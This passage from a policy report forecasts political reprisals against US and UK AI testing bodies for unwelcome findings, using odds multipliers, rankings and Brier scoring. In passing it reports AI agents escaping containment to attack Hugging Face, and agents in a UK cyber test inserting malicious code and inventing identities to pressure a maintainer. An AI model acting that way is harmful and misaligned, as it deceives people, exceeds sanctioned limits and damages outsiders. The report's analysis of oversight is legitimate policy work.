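Officials would therefore most likely delay or classify the report, and they would blame China if it came out. They would be more tempted to punish the centre if the result leaked while the president was claiming victory, because they would then have to explain the concealment as well as the result, and they would look for the leaker among the centre's staff.

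Correcting its earlier work could be riskier for the centre than finding that a Chinese model outperformed American ones. If the centre announced that its estimate of an eight-month American lead should have been two months, nobody could blame Beijing for the error. Trump's 2025 complaint about the labour statistics was also partly about a correction.

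## Assessing findings that support unwelcome regulation or concern bias and speech

Some findings, such as that a model has escaped its test environment or is helping to build its successor, are unwelcome because they give opponents of the government's policy a reason to demand a new law. Findings about discrimination, political slant, misinformation or persuasion instead start an argument over whether a government should measure such things at all.

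Findings that support regulation and findings about bias or speech need separate forecasts because American officials have treated the two subjects very differently. In 2025 officials removed bias and misinformation from much federal AI work, so many findings were never produced. They also played down warnings about dangerous capabilities that year, but by the summer of 2026 they were asking companies to submit models for testing.

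### Removing bias and misinformation from federal AI work

In March 2025 NIST sent new terms to the outside scientists who worked with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED article, NIST stopped listing "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them. It also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing the origin of content. The new priority was "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

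In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide that helps organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems.

The same day, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that allows agencies to buy only language models whose developers aimed for truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model. The order doesn't forbid research on bias. It creates a use for tests of political slant, though it doesn't assign them to the US centre.

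The change of direction lasted into 2026, when NIST renamed the consortium of outside organisations that had supported the institute and said that "reorienting" it would help carry out the action plan, as The National (2026) reported. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, according to NIST, which also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Britain had made a similar choice in February 2025, when it excluded bias from the UK institute's focus.

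No known finding prompted any of the American measures, so they count as a narrowing of remit rather than retaliation. The objection behind them also predated the administration. In July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the commerce secretary that "algorithmic discrimination" was an "alarmist phrase" meant to justify the policing and possible censorship of AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

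### The arguments over censorship and hidden harms

The government argues that officials and developers used concern about bias to distort what AI systems tell people. Trump's order gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in its images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

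These examples show that attempts to reduce bias can make a model less accurate. They don't show that government testers caused the problem, and a voluntary framework can't censor anyone by itself. The censorship argument is more convincing for misinformation tests. To measure how often a model repeats false claims, testers must first decide which claims are false. On a disputed political question, that decision gives the government some influence over what companies let their models say.

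Critics reply that the harms continue whether or not federal guidance mentions them. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's advice to clients, warned that companies relying on the framework might have to add their own protections against risks it no longer covered. It also doubted that the administration could free them from the growing number of state and local AI rules. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) argued that the United States already had little red tape to remove.

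The critics' case is strongest on discrimination. Testers can send a hiring tool identical applications under different names and count the rejections for each name, without taking a side on any political question. The president's order condemns discrimination by race or sex, which it lists as part of DEI. Officials could therefore quote the order to defend such a test, but any who disliked the result could still dismiss it as a DEI exercise.

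### How a research ban affects the forecast

The expected number of reprisals is the number of findings multiplied by the chance that each one provokes a reprisal. A testing body that published five findings on bias a year, each with a 20% chance of provoking a reprisal, could expect one reprisal a year. If the government bans the research, there are no findings and so no reprisals, but the ban doesn't reduce the chance that a given finding would provoke one if published. It may even raise that chance, because a tester who published the finding would also be defying an instruction.

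The US centre has made no findings about bias since 2025, so the lack of reprisals over bias is not evidence of tolerance. A forecaster would be wrong to count those two years as cases in which a finding drew no retaliation.

Permitted work could still produce a few such findings. The US centre's September 2025 test for Chinese Communist Party narratives found that American models repeated some too, and a journalist could have led with that result. Tests of persuasion, which the UK institute lists among its subjects, might show that a model persuades voters to support one party more easily than another.

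Political slant in a model that the government wants to buy is probably the most dangerous of these subjects. At the signing of the order, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Finding little left-wing slant would undercut that complaint, and finding right-wing slant in a favoured firm's chatbot could lose the firm federal contracts. Either result can be stated in one plain sentence, and officials could easily call the testers partisan. The US centre is unlikely to publish such a finding in 2027, but a reprisal would be likely if it did.

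### Whether warnings about danger are still unwelcome

In February 2025, a warning that a model had crossed a danger threshold would have annoyed the White House. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios (2025) noted that the US institute's staff had not been invited to the summit.

By the summer of 2026 the administration had restricted Anthropic's newest models on security grounds and set up its voluntary testing framework. Some AI executives who had supported deregulation complained that this improvised crackdown was worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report summarised in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

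The companies changed their positions too. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four largest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other on 12 September 2026. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios column, describes the more detailed proposals they made on 30 November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to have the power to block training or releases. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs prove their safeguards work before building systems beyond an agreed level of intelligence.

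A company that has publicly asked for limits would look foolish if it attacked a testing body for reporting danger, so such a finding is less likely to lead to complaints and then punishment than it was in 2025.

The White House did not move as far as the companies. In September Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). David Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He wanted product liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause, instead of government approval, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).

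In October, Sacks wrote that parts of a bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable" if they covered only true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He warned that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and hurt startups. Other people in Washington were tired of the industry's leaders, whom *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described as a growing political liability.

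Whether the White House resents a warning now depends mostly on what the warning would require it to do. Officials can accept a finding that calls for a repair or a private conversation with the company. A finding that seems to require government approval of new models still conflicts with public statements by Trump and Sacks. This could change again before the end of 2027, so a forecaster should judge a finding by the politics when it is released rather than when testing begins.

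Distrust of the companies could also spread to the testers. In a 2024 letter, Cruz complained of officials "closely tied to the companies that already dominate the industry", and his first example was Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. If the US centre published a result that supported Amodei's plan, its opponents could revive that complaint.

### How a test result could acquire legal force

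The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would give some findings legal force that they now lack. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems permanently and create a federal department to enforce the ban.

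It would also pause work on advanced AI until the department had staff and rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Applying that limit requires no testing, because a company can add up the operations it used.

Another part of the bill depends on what a model can do. According to Reason's opinion article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call's report also lists the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Testing bodies already study several of these abilities.

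In early November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had improved between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Under the bill, a prosecutor could cite such an estimate as evidence that the models greatly accelerate AI research, even if the testers meant only to describe a trend. The company would have to stop using the models, and anyone who had recklessly broken the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

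The wording would also let small error rates in individual tests add up to a high rate of legal errors. Suppose each of the six traits has a separate test that wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. If the errors are independent, a harmless model has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of failing at least one test. A company facing a ban based on such evidence would have a strong reason to attack the tests, whatever its chief executive had said about slowing down.

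The sponsors have said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason's article concludes that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. This serious objection to the drafting helps explain why the bill has little support outside the progressive wing of the Democratic Party. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could veto the bill.

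Narrower laws are more plausible. The day after METR published its estimate, Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, though there is no evidence that the estimate prompted the call. He thought a short bill on that subject might attract Republicans. The AI Kill Switch Act, which already has support from both parties, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down an AI system capable of catastrophic harm (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary, who would probably ask the US centre for evidence. A 2025 Senate bill reproduced by congress.wiki would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying advanced systems without complying with its requirements. Politicians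 in Britain have also proposed a ban on superintelligence (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

Test results can affect legislation even when they have no formal role in it. When Sanders announced the bill, he cited the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped containment during a safety exercise, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A company ran that exercise, so the case is weak evidence of how politicians would treat a government tester whose work led to a similar bill.

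If a law gave findings direct consequences, its opponents would probably try to influence the tests in advance. They could seek a friendly director, a higher threshold or a narrower definition of "greatly accelerate". If they succeeded, there would be fewer findings that provoke retaliation.

### When a reassuring result is unwelcome

A government that wants strict rules might resent a finding that AI is less dangerous than it has claimed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports the kind of result that could cause this. The trial randomly divided 153 people with little biology experience into a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 and a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material.

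Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial's combined estimate was that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic benefit from those models, but weak evidence about a modest one. It can't establish how much the much stronger models of late 2026 would help.

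These limits would protect a testing body that published a similar result. A minister who favoured regulation could say that the models were old and that the next ones might be more dangerous, without calling the testers wrong. Companies would welcome the finding and defend the testers. A finding of danger is harder to dismiss as outdated, because later models are unlikely to be less capable.

A reassuring finding about a danger is more likely to provoke retaliation when the government has already used that danger to justify an action. The election statement that led to Christopher Krebs's firing and the intelligence memo on Venezuela both cast doubt on a threat that the president was relying on.

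The closest parallel in AI came in June 2026, when the US centre took a favourable view of Anthropic's safeguards just after the Commerce Department had shut down the company's models as a security risk. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would create the same problem if testers later found the system harmless. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has used the UK institute's warnings to argue for an international agreement. A reassuring report from the institute shortly before his G20 summit in 2027 would be awkward, but it is unlikely because it would contradict the institute's own letter of November 2026.

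### Measuring a risk and recommending a law

Testers often try to stay out of politics by reporting what they measured and leaving the response to others. Moving from a measurement to a recommendation usually requires judging whether the number is high enough to matter.

| Statement | Invented example | Who is most likely to object |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The model completed the attack in six of ten tries | The company, if the report names it |
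| Interpretation | The model is too dangerous for general release | Officials who approved the model |
| Recommendation | Congress should require a licence for such models | Everyone who opposes the law |

David Nutt was dismissed more for criticising policy than for ranking drugs, which suggests that avoiding recommendations helps. But the head of the US labour statistics bureau recommended nothing and still lost her job. Reporting only measurements protects a testing body from the accusation that it is lobbying, but helps little when those measurements contradict a leader.

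Some proposed laws would make it harder to keep testing separate from policy. One bill, as summarised by Senator Blackburn's office, would have a federal body standardise safety tests for frontier models and also send Congress annual recommendations on AI oversight. Anyone who disliked the recommendations could then question the tests. The discussion draft from Representative Obernolte's office puts the US centre in the same law as the rules for frontier developers and has the commerce secretary appoint its director.

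The separation disappears if a law attaches a ban to a test result. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a finding that a model can automate AI research would also mean that the model was illegal. Legislators could reduce the pressure on testers by writing the numerical threshold into the law. Testers could help by publishing their methods before they see any results, as the US centre did when it chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Companies and politicians would still object to the consequences, but they would find it harder to claim that the testers had chosen the outcome.

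## Estimating and ranking the probabilities

A finding leads to retaliation in three stages. Testers obtain it, people outside the testing body learn of it, and someone then punishes the body. The chance of a reprisal is the product of three probabilities:

1. the chance that the finding arises;
2. the chance that it becomes known outside the body, if it arises;
3. the chance of a reprisal within twelve months, if it becomes known.

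"Known" here means public, whether through a report, a company's system card or a leak. A reprisal is any of the four adverse acts in the strict and loose forecast questions, if the finding probably caused it.

In an invented example, an explosive finding has a 30% chance of arising, a 10% chance of becoming known if it arises, and a 40% chance of provoking a reprisal once known. Its overall chance of provoking a reprisal is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.012, or 1.2%. A milder finding with chances of 80%, 60% and 5% has an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.024, or 2.4%. The explosive finding is eight times as likely to provoke a reprisal once public, but the milder one is twice as likely to do so overall because it arises and becomes known more often. A director deciding whether to publish needs the chances of a reprisal after publication (40% and 5%), while someone predicting next year's events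 needs the overall chances (1.2% and 2.4%).

Officials try hardest to hide the results they would most resent. A forecaster who sees few such results in public should therefore lower the second number and leave the third unchanged.

### Updating the odds

The third probability is the hardest to estimate. One method starts from a base rate, converts it to odds, and adjusts the odds for the features of the finding. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a base rate of 3% gives odds of 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.031. If contradicting a leader multiplies the odds by 4, naming a favoured firm multiplies them by 3, and releasing the result jointly with another country halves them, a finding with all three features has odds of 0.031 × 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.186. This is a probability of 0.186 ÷ 1.186, or about 16%.

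Each multiplier compares a finding that has the feature with a similar one that lacks it. The multipliers apply to odds because multiplying a probability directly can push it above 100%, for example from 20% to 120%.

Multiplying is correct only when the pieces of evidence are independent. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, illustrates this with two boxes of balls. Drawing a white ball makes one box 13 times more credible than the other. If someone returns the ball, shakes the box and draws white again, the factor rises to 13 × 13 = 169. Without the shake, the same ball might come out twice, so the second draw would not justify multiplying by 13 again.

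The political features that make retaliation more likely tend to overlap. A finding that contradicts a leader is also likely to fit into one plain sentence and to draw accusations of partisanship, and all three features may reflect the same embarrassment. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a paper that combines many indicators of whether AI systems might be conscious, compares this problem to buying two newspapers that took their story from the same wire service. The second newspaper adds some information, but less than independent reporting would.

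Treating overlapping features as independent can greatly inflate a forecast. If each of the six features that recur before reprisals doubled the odds, a finding with all six would have its odds multiplied by 64, which raises a 4% base rate to 73%. If the features overlap so much that all six carry only as much information as three, the multiplier is 8 and the probability is 25%.

A practical remedy is to merge overlapping features before estimating any probabilities. Heckerman (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, gives an example from Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. The size and distribution of dead tissue were strongly related, so its builders replaced them with a single feature that had four possible values.

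### Inputs that the evidence supports

The rough base rate of retaliation, drawn from other government bodies, was 10% after a prominent unwelcome finding. That rate came from rulings that the government had broken the law, which inherently contradict the government, so multiplying it for contradiction would count the same feature twice. Dividing the odds by 3 to remove that feature gives just under 4%. The American base rate is rounded up to 4%, or odds of 1 to 24, because the head of the US centre is easier to remove than the head of the Government Accountability Office.

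| Feature of the finding | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts someone with power over the testing body | 3 | Present in three of six famous reprisals |
| Costs a favoured firm money or standing | 2 | Back surgeons and gun owners' groups got results, but no AI company is known to have sought a tester's punishment |
| Calls for a delay or offers no quick repair | 2 | Incentives only |
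| Concerns a subject that officials told the body to drop | 4 | Official hostility to work on bias since 2025 |
| Gives officials another target, or has powerful supporters | 0.5 | After Amazon reported a jailbreak in June 2026, officials restricted Anthropic's models |

All five multipliers are judgements. The first depends on an assumption about what share of unpunished findings contradicted a leader, which nobody has counted. Three of the six reprisals followed such a contradiction. If a quarter of unpunished findings also contradicted a leader, the odds of a reprisal would be three times as high with a contradiction as without one. If half of them did, contradiction would make no difference.

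A base rate of 2% seems fair for the UK institute. AISI published at least five reports between April and October 2026 with unwelcome results about Anthropic or OpenAI models, and no minister is known to have punished it for any of them. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, and none is yet a year old.

One of the five is more telling because the institute had to explain its own conduct. In early August, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept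 it.

Ministers had an easy excuse to discipline the institute, but the government appointed the institute's vice-chair the following month and promised it £120 million on 23 October. That same day, the institute published its investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. The government's response suggests considerable patience, although the incident did not contradict anything ministers had said.

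### The ranking

The ranking orders eight specific findings by how likely each is to provoke a reprisal in the United States once it is public. The probabilities are judgements. The ranges in brackets show how each probability would change if the base rate were half or twice as high. They don't account for errors in the multipliers.

| Rank | Finding | US | UK | Likeliest reprisal | Main reason |
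|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A favoured firm's chatbot has a right-wing slant | 50% (33–68%) | 4% (2–8%) | Removal of the director | It undercuts Trump's complaint about "woke" AI and comes from work that officials had stopped |
| 2 | A model that the government approved or uses is unsafe | 20% (11–34%) | 11% (6–20%) | US: removal of the director; UK: limits on publishing | Officials share the blame |
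| 3 | A favoured firm's new model is unsafe and should be delayed | 14% (8–26%) | 8% (4–14%) | Ban on publishing | The firm can reach senior officials, and they have no repair to announce |
| 4= | A disfavoured firm's model is safe, though officials are restricting it | 11% (6–21%) | 2% (1–4%) | Bypassing or removal of the director | It makes the restrictions look unjustified |
| 4= | The government's estimate of the American lead over China was too high | 11% (6–21%) | 2% (1–4%) | Removal of the director | Officials must withdraw a boast and can't blame Beijing |
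| 6= | A Chinese model has drawn level with the best American one | 6% (3–12%) | 1% (0.5–2%) | Ban on publishing | It contradicts officials, but they can blame China |
| 6= | AI companies are breaking their voluntary safety promises | 6% (3–12%) | 1% (0.5–2%) | Narrower remit | It weakens the case for voluntary rules, but has many supporters |
| 8 | A disfavoured firm's model is dangerous | 2% (1–4%) | 1% (0.5–2%) | Budget threat from the firm's allies | Officials can punish the firm instead |

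Each American figure comes from multiplying odds of 1 to 24 by the finding's multiplier. The finding about political slant has a multiplier of 3 × 2 × 4 = 24, which gives even odds. A finding that an officially approved model from a favoured supplier is unsafe gets 3 × 2 = 6, and a call to delay a favoured firm's model gets 2 × 2 = 4. The two findings in fourth place get only the multiplier for contradiction. The two in sixth place get 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the last gets 0.5.

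The first figure is the most likely to involve double counting, because hostility to bias research and anger at being contradicted may be the same thing. The scenario it describes is also the least similar to any real case.

The finding about safety promises concerns a voluntary safety pact under which Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" in September 2026, according to ABC News. His administration has not said how it will monitor them. If the US centre reported that companies were breaking the pact, it would be monitoring them without having been asked to.

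British ministers have less at stake in most of these findings. They have not declared American dominance and are not in open conflict with an AI company. Their exclusion of bias was also milder, so it gets a multiplier of 2 rather than 4. The main exception is a finding that a model used in public services is unsafe.

The British figures exclude the loss of early access to models because ministers don't impose it. Companies or the White House restricted access twice in September 2026, and each time there was perhaps a 5% chance that a finding was the cause. Dividing the combined chance among about five unwelcome reports gives about 2% per report. For a report urging a company to delay its launch, the chance might rise to 8%, the same as the chance of a reprisal by ministers.

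### Which findings would cause the most American reprisals

The order changes when the chances that each finding arises and becomes public in 2027 are included.

| Finding | Arises | Becomes public | Reprisal | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or government-used model is unsafe | 60% | 20% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Disfavoured firm's restricted model is safe | 20% | 50% | 11% | 1.1% |
| Chinese model has drawn level | 30% | 50% | 6% | 0.9% |
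| Favoured firm's model should be delayed | 25% | 20% | 14% | 0.7% |
| Estimate of the American lead was too high | 15% | 40% | 11% | 0.7% |
| Disfavoured firm's model is dangerous | 90% | 30% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Favoured firm's chatbot has a right-wing slant | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Companies are breaking safety promises | 40% | 20% | 6% | 0.5% |

Political slant falls from first place to a tie for last, because the centre is unlikely to test for it and officials would probably stop the result from coming out. A finding that an officially approved model is unsafe now ranks first by a wide margin, since testers find faults in most models they examine and the government is approving more models. A finding is most likely to become public when officials can't control its release, as when a company announces that testers have cleared its product or when anyone can download a Chinese model and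 repeat the test.

Britain's estimate is closer to the American one than the ranking suggests. The UK institute mostly tests leading models rather than the public services built on them, so it might have a 30% chance of finding a serious fault in a model that the government uses. But it publishes much more freely, which could put the second probability at 60%. That gives 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.11 = 2.0%, compared with 2.4% for the US centre.

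The eight American figures add up to about 7%. That sum leaves out other kinds of findings, which might add two percentage points, and results that only officials see. Officials have less reason to punish a testing body for a result they can withhold, but the publication stop of June 2026 may have been a response to such a result. Allowing four points for results withheld from the public brings the total to about 13% for 2027.

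The centre's own history provides a check on this estimate. A 25% chance that at least one of the acts between February 2025 and October 2026 was retaliation is equivalent to about 16% a year. The two figures are close, but they depend on many of the same judgements, so their agreement is only modest support.

### How circumstances change the estimates

These figures apply if one country releases the finding alone and names the model, under the conditions of late 2026. The overall estimate of 2.4% for the American finding about an unsafe approved model shows how the probability changes when those conditions change.

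Joint release by the two institutes might multiply the odds of a reprisal by 0.7, lowering its probability from 20% to 15%, because punishing one institute does not remove a result that the other has also published. But the US government could not easily suppress a joint report, so the chance of the finding becoming public might rise from 20% to 60%. The overall risk would then be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.15 = 5.4%, more than double the risk without joint release. Joint release therefore lowers the risk for an institute that would have published anyway, but raises it for one whose findings would otherwise have stayed hidden. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, naming both models. Their 2026 report on Kimi K3 did not name the American models.

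*Unnamed models* offer less protection, because so few companies make the leading ones. A multiplier of 0.8 would lower the 20% to 17%.

Officials have classified the cyber benchmarking described in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If they classified this whole test too, the finding might have only a 5% chance of becoming public, and only through a leak. Officials looking for the leaker would be angrier. If that doubled the odds of a reprisal, its probability would rise to 33%, and the overall probability would be 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.33, or about 1%. The risk of a private reprisal would remain.

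A founding statute would lower the probability of retaliation only slightly, by a multiplier of 0.9. It would mainly make the centre harder to close, but the commerce secretary would still appoint the director under the draft that DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes.

The centre's defenders in Congress can do more to protect its budget than its director, whose removal Congress does not have to approve. Roll Call reported that Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, supported authorising more money for the centre. Senator Budd's office copied his letter about the publication stop to the commerce secretary and four other senior officials. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell,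 Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. If budget threats account for 5 of the 20 percentage points and losing these allies would double them, the total would rise to 25%. OpenAI's support also matters more for the budget, since a company can lobby over money but usually learns of a dismissal afterwards.

Public concern about AI discourages retaliation, because an administration that punished a tester amid reports of out-of-control agents would look reckless. But it also gives journalists a reason to cover an alarming result. If concern multiplied the odds of a reprisal for a publicized result by 0.8 and raised the chance of publicity from 20% to 25%, the overall probability of retaliation would rise only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

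### How much of the order survives

Changing the base rate moves every American figure in the same direction and doesn't affect the ranking. Changing the multiplier for one finding is more likely to change the ranking. Political slant still ranks first if its multiplier is halved, which lowers the chance of a reprisal from 50% to 33%. It also stays first if the multiplier for an approved model is doubled, which raises that finding's figure to 33%. A disfavoured firm's dangerous model stays last even if its odds are doubled, because its chance rises only to 4%.

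Second place is less secure, because halving the odds for an approved model lowers its probability from 20% to 11%, below that for a favoured firm's model that testers want delayed. The ranks from second to seventh are best read as two loose groups, one at roughly 10% to 20% and the other at about 6%.

In the calculation for 2027, the finding that an approved model is unsafe still ranks first if any one of its three inputs is halved, though narrowly (1.2% against 1.1%). It also stays first if any single input for another finding is doubled, but loses first place if both changes are made together. The order of the other findings is sensitive to a change in a single input. Halving one input moves the clearing of a disfavoured firm from second to fifth, and doubling one moves broken safety promises from last to third.

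The total is less certain than the order. Halving all three inputs for every finding divides each result by eight, which cuts the total from 7% to about 1% but leaves the order unchanged.

### Scoring the forecast

Nobody can score a forecast of retaliation directly, because motives are hidden, so the forecaster first has to convert it into answers to the strict and loose questions. For an unsafe approved model in the United States, the 20% chance of retaliation becomes about 10% on the strict question if a document surfaces in half of the cases. On the loose question it becomes 62% to 74%, because, judging by the centre's recent record, the chance of an adverse act is 53% to 68% whatever the testers find. The British equivalent on the loose question is only 11% to 23%. Two people who agree on the chance of retaliation could therefore publish numbers as far apart as 10% and 74%.

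The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if no reprisal follows and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if one does. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster averages them over many questions. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives the original formula, which adds the squared errors for each possible outcome and so doubles both numbers. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula.

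The score rewards honest forecasts, because someone who believes an event has a 20% chance gets the best expected score by saying 20%. Brier warned that a forecaster who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". The score also needs a benchmark for comparison. In Brier's example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale, while always forecasting the overall frequency of rain would have scored 0.42.

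When events are rare, it takes many forecasts for the score to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose testing bodies publish ten unwelcome findings and one leads to a reprisal. A forecaster who gave each finding a 16% chance of reprisal scores 0.094 on the simpler scale, and one who gave each 3% scores 0.095, which is nearly the same even though the first forecast was about five times higher.

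The score is more informative when split into parts. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, separates reliability (whether events forecast at 20% happen about 20% of the time), resolution (whether the forecasts distinguish risky cases from safe ones) and uncertainty (how hard the events are to predict). In Kolassa's example of 64 forecasts, a score of 0.199 comes from 0.012 for reliability, minus 0.061 for resolution, plus 0.249 for uncertainty. Resolution is the main test of the ranking of findings. Two testing bodies would need many years to produce 64 comparable cases, so a forecaster should also score the earlier stages, such as whether each finding became public by the end of 2027. A finding that never becomes public leaves its third probability untested, so it should not count as a correct prediction of no reprisal.

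### Errors in other people's forecasts

The forecast should record each firm's standing with the government on the day the finding comes out. That standing changes quickly, and Hickok argued that the June 2026 executive order lets the administration create winners and losers among AI companies. A forecaster who waits until after a reprisal to decide that the firm was favoured makes the theory impossible to disprove, and this error is easy to miss.

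Some forecasts count punishment for an accident as punishment for a finding. If a British minister had dismissed the institute's director over the August incident, the obvious reason would have been the harm the institute's test caused to outsiders. The agents' deceptive behaviour was also a finding, so the two reasons would be hard to separate, but a forecaster should at least say which kind of punishment the question covers.

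Personnel records need similar care because a resignation can be voluntary or forced. MeriTalk counted Collin Burns and Chris Fall as two directors who resigned within three months, but also relayed a report that officials had asked Burns to go. Counting all resignations or none of them would therefore misstate the number of forced departures.

Adding up the risks of many findings can also mislead, because the same few officials would respond to all of them and reprisals may come in clusters. A percentage is ambiguous if the forecaster doesn't say whether it assumes the finding is already public, which could be the difference between 20% and 2.4%.

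### Events that should move the estimates

One reprisal should change a forecast more than a year without one. Suppose testers in the United States publish a finding that an approved model is unsafe, and a forecaster thinks the chance of a reprisal within a year is equally likely to be 11% or 34%, an average of 22.5%. If the year passes without a reprisal, the estimate for the next such finding falls only to about 21%. If a reprisal follows, it rises to about 28%.

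Several events in 2027 could justify larger changes:

- **A document about 2026.** An email or testimony showing that officials imposed the publication stop because of a test result would justify moving every American estimate to the top of its range.
- **An end to the publication stop.** If the US centre could publish freely about American models, the chance that a finding becomes public might triple, and the overall risk with it. The change would also suggest greater tolerance, which should offset part of the increase.
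- **Congressional investigations.** A Democratic Congress can demand documents and question officials. That makes budget reprisals less likely to succeed, but it makes proof of any retaliation likelier to emerge, so the strict forecast should rise relative to the underlying estimate.
- **A permanent director for the US centre.** Removing one would cost the administration more than replacing an acting head, especially if the new director had the commerce secretary's confidence.
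- **A British finding about a public service.** The UK institute has not yet seriously embarrassed its own ministers. If it did so and kept its director, remit and freedom to publish for a year, the 11% should fall by more than the American example suggests, because so little evidence supports the present figure.

If the prime minister or commerce secretary were replaced, the features that depend on that person's public claims would need to be reassessed from scratch, because the successor may feel no need to defend a model that a predecessor approved.
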